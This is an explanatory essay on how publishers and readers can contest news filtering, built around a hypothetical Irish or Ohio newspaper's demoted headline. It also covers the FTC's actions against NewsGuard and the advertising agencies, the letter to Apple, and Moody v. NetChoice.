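Suppose Millbrook is in Ireland and the Courier belongs to the country's press council. On 12 January the newspaper posts "Council decides future of Millbrook pool" on a very large social network, whose terms forbid clickbait. The network's classifier flags the headline.

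If the network has accepted the Courier's declaration as a media organisation, it has to send its reasons before demoting the post. The editor then has 24 hours to reply, and the best reply depends on the rule. If the terms ban misleading headlines, the editor can point out that the council did decide the pool's future and that the article reports the decision. If they ban headlines that withhold the main fact, an accurate headline can still break the rule. The editor would have to argue that the pool's closure wasn't essential information, which would be hard.

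If the network demotes the post anyway, the Courier can make an internal complaint and have a person review it. If that fails and the newspaper goes to a dispute body on 20 January, a decision could take until 20 April, after the pool has closed. Winning might still help with later headlines if the network corrects its classifier or removes a mark against the newspaper, but the Act's complaint rules require the network only to reverse its decision about this post.

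The editor could get the story back into people's feeds much faster by reposting it as "Council votes to close Millbrook pool". That makes sense for one story, but if every newspaper finds it quicker to change the headline than to appeal, the network will rarely learn that its rule is wrong. Suppose the Courier publishes 20 good articles a week, the filter wrongly demotes 5% of them, and each complaint takes three hours. Contesting every wrong demotion would take about 150 hours a year, or nearly four working weeks.

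The Courier has fewer options if Discover drops the article. Without a manual action or policy notice in Search Console, the editor may see only that traffic has fallen, which could also mean few people were interested. Google's concessions on site reputation don't help, because the article contains no content from an outside company.

### The same headline in Ohio

If Millbrook is in Ohio, no federal law requires the social network to notify the Courier, give a reason or review the decision. The network can choose to offer an appeal and decide which cases it accepts. The Courier could complain to the Federal Trade Commission, but the agency doesn't rule on individual headlines, and free-speech law gives companies considerable protection when they choose what to show.

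An American publisher subject to a manual action by Google gets the same notice and right to request reconsideration as an Irish one. Google's promise of quick, detailed answers under its site reputation policy applies only to websites in the European Economic Area. An American editor facing an automated demotion is in much the same position as an Irish one and can do little except change the headline, ask readers to follow the newspaper, or reach them by email.

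### The reader who never saw it

A Millbrook resident who swims on Tuesdays may have lost more than the Courier did, but doesn't know there is anything to contest. In Ireland, the resident can read the network's ranking criteria and switch to a feed without profiling. If the network doesn't provide these, the resident can complain to the national regulator. The complaint has to be about a breach of the Act, and showing fewer stories from the Courier isn't a breach in itself. In Ohio, the resident has only the settings the company chooses to offer.

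A practical reason to give publishers more rights than readers is that a publisher knows what it published and can defend it, while each article may have thousands of potential readers, most of whom wouldn't have opened it. If a filter excluded 135 articles a day for each of a million readers, notifying them of every exclusion would take 135 million notices a day, and hardly anyone would read them.

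A public, searchable list of excluded articles, with the rule applied to each, would be more useful. Residents could check what a filter had done with the Courier's stories and ask the company to review one. The list would also help makers of clickbait learn what gets past the classifier, but the company could reduce this by leaving out the scores and publishing entries a day late. Residents would still have time to object before March, though they would first need to hear about the pool from somebody else or regularly check the list.

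## Governments and the choice of standard

A government could require companies to publish this kind of list of excluded articles without telling them what to exclude. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has involved itself in the choice of standard. It has investigated NewsGuard, restricted how advertising agencies use ratings like NewsGuard's, and warned Apple about the outlets it features in Apple News.

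### The demand for NewsGuard's records

Software places most online advertisements. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, too many for agency staff to check. Agencies and their clients therefore use ratings or exclusion lists to keep advertisements off sites that might embarrass the brand, a practice the industry calls "brand safety". A low rating can cost an outlet advertising revenue even if every news filter lets its articles through.

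In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" of conservative and independent media, possibly illegally. He became chairman in January 2025, and on 20 May the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered the company's ratings, methods, finances, customers and communications since its founding in 2018.

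NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages but objected to identifying its customers. In January 2026 FTC staff sent a letter about what they still wanted. NewsGuard says in its complaint that staff still insisted on the whole original demand, including the names of all subscribers. Ferguson writes in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the letter treated all but five requests as satisfied and excluded individual people from the request about customers. He quotes NewsGuard's own lawyers acknowledging that the letter treated the other requests as satisfied, so the complaint seems to overstate what was outstanding. NewsGuard asked the FTC to cancel the demand anyway, and the agency refused in March.

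### What the advertising orders forbid

In June 2025 the FTC proposed to approve the merger of Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the world's largest advertising companies, if Omnicom made no agreements that hindered advertising "based on political or ideological viewpoints" (*Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2025). Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, objected that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard. NewsGuard says it rates journalistic practice, not politics.

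The FTC then widened the wording. The final version, the FTC's *Decision and Order* of 26 September 2025, covers three grounds for choosing between publishers:

- political or ideological viewpoints, including opinions about whether news reporting is true
- adherence to journalistic standards or ethics set by a third party
- commitment to diversity, equity or inclusion

The order doesn't name NewsGuard. It forbids Omnicom from relying on ratings or lists based on these grounds when it decides where in the United States to place clients' advertisements. Omnicom also can't agree with third parties to turn clients away on these grounds, or to refuse a client's request to advertise with a particular publisher. It can still use such a list if a client expressly directs it to. The order doesn't protect fraudulent content.

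Suppose the Millbrook Courier has a NewsGuard score of 55. Omnicom can't use that score to drop the newspaper from all its clients' campaigns. If a bank tells Omnicom to keep the bank's advertisements off sites that score below 60, Omnicom can do so, but it can't offer the bank's list of excluded sites to an airline.

On 15 April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, and announced settlements the same day. MediaPost's *FTC* (2026) quotes the complaint's central allegation that the agencies used their trade associations to set a common "brand safety floor". Sites that carried "misinformation" fell below it and risked losing all advertising from the agencies' clients. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which binds WPP, is similar but not identical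 to Omnicom's order.

| | Omnicom | WPP |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with rival agencies to limit business with a publisher over its news or commentary | Forbidden if based on the three grounds | Forbidden on any ground |
| Relying on ratings or lists based on the three grounds | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lists a client asks for | Allowed if "developed" at the client's direction | Allowed if "developed, acquired, or adopted" at the client's direction |
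| Offering one client's list to another | Forbidden | Forbidden if based on the three grounds |
| Duration | 10 years | 10 years |

The two orders' different wording on clients' lists could matter to NewsGuard. Its ratings already exist, so a client would acquire or adopt them, which WPP's order plainly allows. Omnicom's order is less clear on this, although it separately exempts agreements between Omnicom and a client about that client's own spending.

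Havas later accepted a similar order, and the FTC describes it as the last of the "Big Six" agencies to do so. Omnicom and WPP admitted no wrongdoing. Because all the agencies settled, no court has tested the evidence that they colluded.

### NewsGuard in court

NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026, represented by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. It asked the court to declare both the records demand and the Omnicom condition unconstitutional.

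The FTC withdrew the demand within days of the April settlement. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the FTC's lawyer telling the judge that the settlement had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard". NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made matters worse by extending the Omnicom restrictions to three more advertising agencies.

Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, which would have protected it while the case continued. NewsGuard's attorney said the judge had found no proof of irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The ruling leaves open whether the FTC retaliated against the company, and NewsGuard can ask for an injunction again.

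NewsGuard appealed instead. It argued in a brief that the financial burden of the investigation restricts its speech, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case on 6 October. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about harm from the FTC's orders. The court doesn't appear to have ruled since.

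Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group, did better against a similar FTC demand. It had reported in November 2023 that X was placing big brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. In August 2025, Sparkle Sooknanan, another judge in the same courthouse, found that the demand was probably retaliation and blocked it. In October, the appeals court voted two to one to keep the block in place during the FTC's appeal (MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*).

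Ferguson says the cases differ because Media Matters named a specific article, while NewsGuard hasn't said which of its statements provoked the demand. This is a fair objection to any argument from timing, since NewsGuard publishes ratings so often that any action against it would closely follow one. But an official can also retaliate against a continuing activity, and NewsGuard has evidence besides timing.

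### Collusion or retaliation

The FTC's best argument is that an agreement among the six largest advertising agencies to use a single standard takes choices away from newspapers and advertisers, whether or not NewsGuard's ratings are fair. When agencies choose their standards separately, a newspaper rejected by one can still get advertising through the others, and an advertiser who dislikes one agency's policy can hire another. Competition law can forbid such an agreement even when the standard is sensible.

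NewsGuard says it can't be a serious antitrust target because it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools, but a small company can hold records of an agreement between large ones. The FTC also sent demands to agencies, trade associations and other rating organisations, and 17 were still outstanding in March. Ferguson argues that this breadth shows the FTC would have sent NewsGuard a demand whatever it had published. But the recipients included Media Matters and the Global Disinformation Index, another rating group that Ferguson had criticised, so a broad investigation could still have had a political motive.

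NewsGuard's best evidence is the text of the orders. WPP's order includes a ban on agreements between rivals, a ban that would stop collusion under any standard. The other clauses also stop an agency that acts alone from relying on a rating firm's journalistic standards, though it may still choose sites by price or audience. The FTC could answer that agencies following the same rating can produce the effect of an agreement without speaking to each other. But agencies following a shared list of gambling sites can do the same, and the orders don't restrict such lists.

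The change in wording also supports NewsGuard's case. Newsmax's 14-page comment mentioned NewsGuard more than a dozen times, and the FTC added the words about journalistic standards afterwards. NewsGuard says only Newsmax and groups it funds had asked for this kind of change, though Ferguson also cites a comment from the British broadcaster GB News. Ferguson argues that an order issued after the records demand can't have caused it. That is true, but NewsGuard uses the order as evidence of the FTC's motive, which its later actions can reveal.

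Ferguson's own remarks are damaging too. In an April 2025 interview quoted in NewsGuard's complaint, he said regulators can audit, investigate and "cost you a lot of money", so the easiest course is to do what they say. NewsGuard puts its legal costs at nearly 30% of its revenue from brand-safety services, and says a long-standing client declined to renew because of "recent developments".

The FTC said that winning the April settlement proved the commission wasn't retaliating against NewsGuard for its views. Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, replied that his company had no contracts with the three agencies. That makes it less likely that the agencies were using NewsGuard to collude, but it also means that NewsGuard lost possible future business from these three orders, not existing contracts.

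On this evidence, the FTC has a decent defence of the records demand, which resembled others in the same investigation. The restriction on journalistic standards is much harder to justify on grounds of collusion alone. Its strongest defence is that it moves the decision from the advertising agency to the client, who can still ask for NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard ignores this exception when it calls the order a blacklist. But many clients leave such details to their advertising agency, which can no longer make NewsGuard its default.

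### The letter to Apple

On 11 February 2026, five days after NewsGuard sued, Ferguson wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about the Media Research Center's count, in which none of 620 Apple News stories came from outlets rated right-leaning. Ferguson accepted that the FTC can't make Apple favour a political position, but argued that choosing news by its politics could break consumer protection law in three ways.

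1. The choices could contradict Apple's terms of service or other statements to its users.
2. Users could reasonably expect something else, so that failing to tell them about the preference would mislead them.
3. The practice could cause users substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

Treating this as deception is reasonable in principle. A reader who is told that an app shows the day's most important news, but gets a selection made to suit one party, has been misled about the product. Apple could fix this by describing its selection honestly, without changing which stories it shows.

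The Media Research Center's count is poor evidence for any of the three theories. Chance alone can't explain a total of zero if Apple had many stories from right-leaning outlets to choose from. If these outlets supplied 5% of the candidates, a selection that ignored politics would have included about 31 of their stories, and the probability of none would be practically zero. If they supplied only 0.2%, the expected number would be about one, and the probability of none would be 29% (treating each choice as independent). Nobody outside Apple can tell which case is closer to the truth without the list of candidates.

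The right-leaning share also depends on how raters label the stories. The Wall Street Journal has conservative opinion pages, but raters often put its news pages in the centre. The group labelled 180 of the stories centrist. If another rater moved 60 of them to the right, the right-leaning share would rise from zero to about 10%.

Even proof that Apple preferred left-leaning outlets wouldn't show that it had deceived anyone. For the first theory, the FTC would have to find a statement by Apple that contradicted the preference. For the second, it could survey users about how they think Apple chooses stories. The third theory seems the weakest, because a reader who wants Fox News can open its website in seconds.

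Ferguson's letter urged Apple to review its practices and correct any problems, but it wasn't a formal complaint or an order. Apple doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

### *Moody v. NetChoice*

Both disputes involve the First Amendment, which limits what the government can do about private speech. The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large social networks moderate posts. The Texas law forbade the networks to remove or demote posts because of the viewpoint expressed.

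The court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also gave guidance on feeds such as Facebook's. She wrote that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's speech by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, even if it leaves out only a few items, and that the state can't override those choices to produce a better balance of opinions. NewsGuard's complaint quotes her statement that the government's role is not to "un-bias" what it considers biased. Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues regarded Kagan's guidance as non-binding.

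Kagan said she was not addressing feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of their own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether any person has made the choice that the First Amendment protects if a company tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and the system determines what that means.

Her question matters for news filters because their standards come from such different places.

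| How the filter chooses | Who supplies the standard | Protection suggested by *Moody* |
|---|---|---|
| Editors pick the top stories | The company's staff | Strong |
| A classifier demotes headlines that omit the main fact, under a written policy | The company, helped by annotators | Probably strong, since the software carries out the company's rule |
| A language model picks the "better" article without further instructions | Mostly the model's training data | Uncertain |
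| Software ranks articles only by predicted clicks | Readers' behaviour | Not decided |

A company whose language model favours certain outlets might struggle to call this its own editorial opinion if it never chose or noticed the preference. It could reply that it chose the model, tested the results and decided to keep them, and this argument is stronger if the company did test them.

The decision also creates some tension for companies that describe their filters as neutral. To be protected as an editor, a company has to say that its selection expresses a judgment. If it has told readers that its software simply finds the best news, Ferguson's deception theory becomes more plausible.

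NewsGuard is in a simpler position because its staff write and approve its ratings. The court that dismissed Consortium News's lawsuit treated those ratings as protected editorial opinion.

### Disclosing a standard or penalising one

A government that requires a company to disclose its standard leaves the company free to choose it. If Google had to publish its definition of clickbait, it could still use any definition it liked, and the Courier's editor could read that definition before writing a headline. A government that forbids or penalises a standard makes part of that choice for the company. The Omnicom and WPP orders do this to agencies that want to follow a rating firm's journalistic standards on their own initiative.

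The orders apply equally to left and right, so an agency can't rely on a conservative group's ratings of journalism any more than on NewsGuard's. But they still disadvantage one idea of quality, which is that outside journalists can judge whether an outlet follows good practice.

Disclosure has constitutional limits too. Florida's law required networks to give a detailed reason each time they removed a post. A federal appeals court had blocked that requirement as too burdensome, noting that YouTube alone removed more than a billion comments in one quarter of 2021. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether such explanations would unduly burden the companies' expression. Describing the standard in general terms takes much less work than explaining each removal, so a requirement to do so is more likely to pass that test.

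Even a general description can be contentious. California required social networks to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In 2024 another federal appeals court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. The same objection could apply to a law requiring companies to explain how their news filters define "misinformation". Requiring them to disclose whether they use outlet ratings, and whose, would probably be safer.

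Publishing a standard also differs from giving records to an official who dislikes it. NewsGuard already published its nine criteria and their weights. The FTC wanted the identities of NewsGuard's customers and the company's internal correspondence about how it developed its methods. These records would have helped investigators look for collusion, but handing them over could also have frightened customers away.

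A less obvious example is in the advertising orders, which require Omnicom and WPP to report to the FTC each year how many times each publisher appears on exclusion lists that clients requested because of political ideology. Clients can still request these lists, but they know that the FTC will receive the counts.
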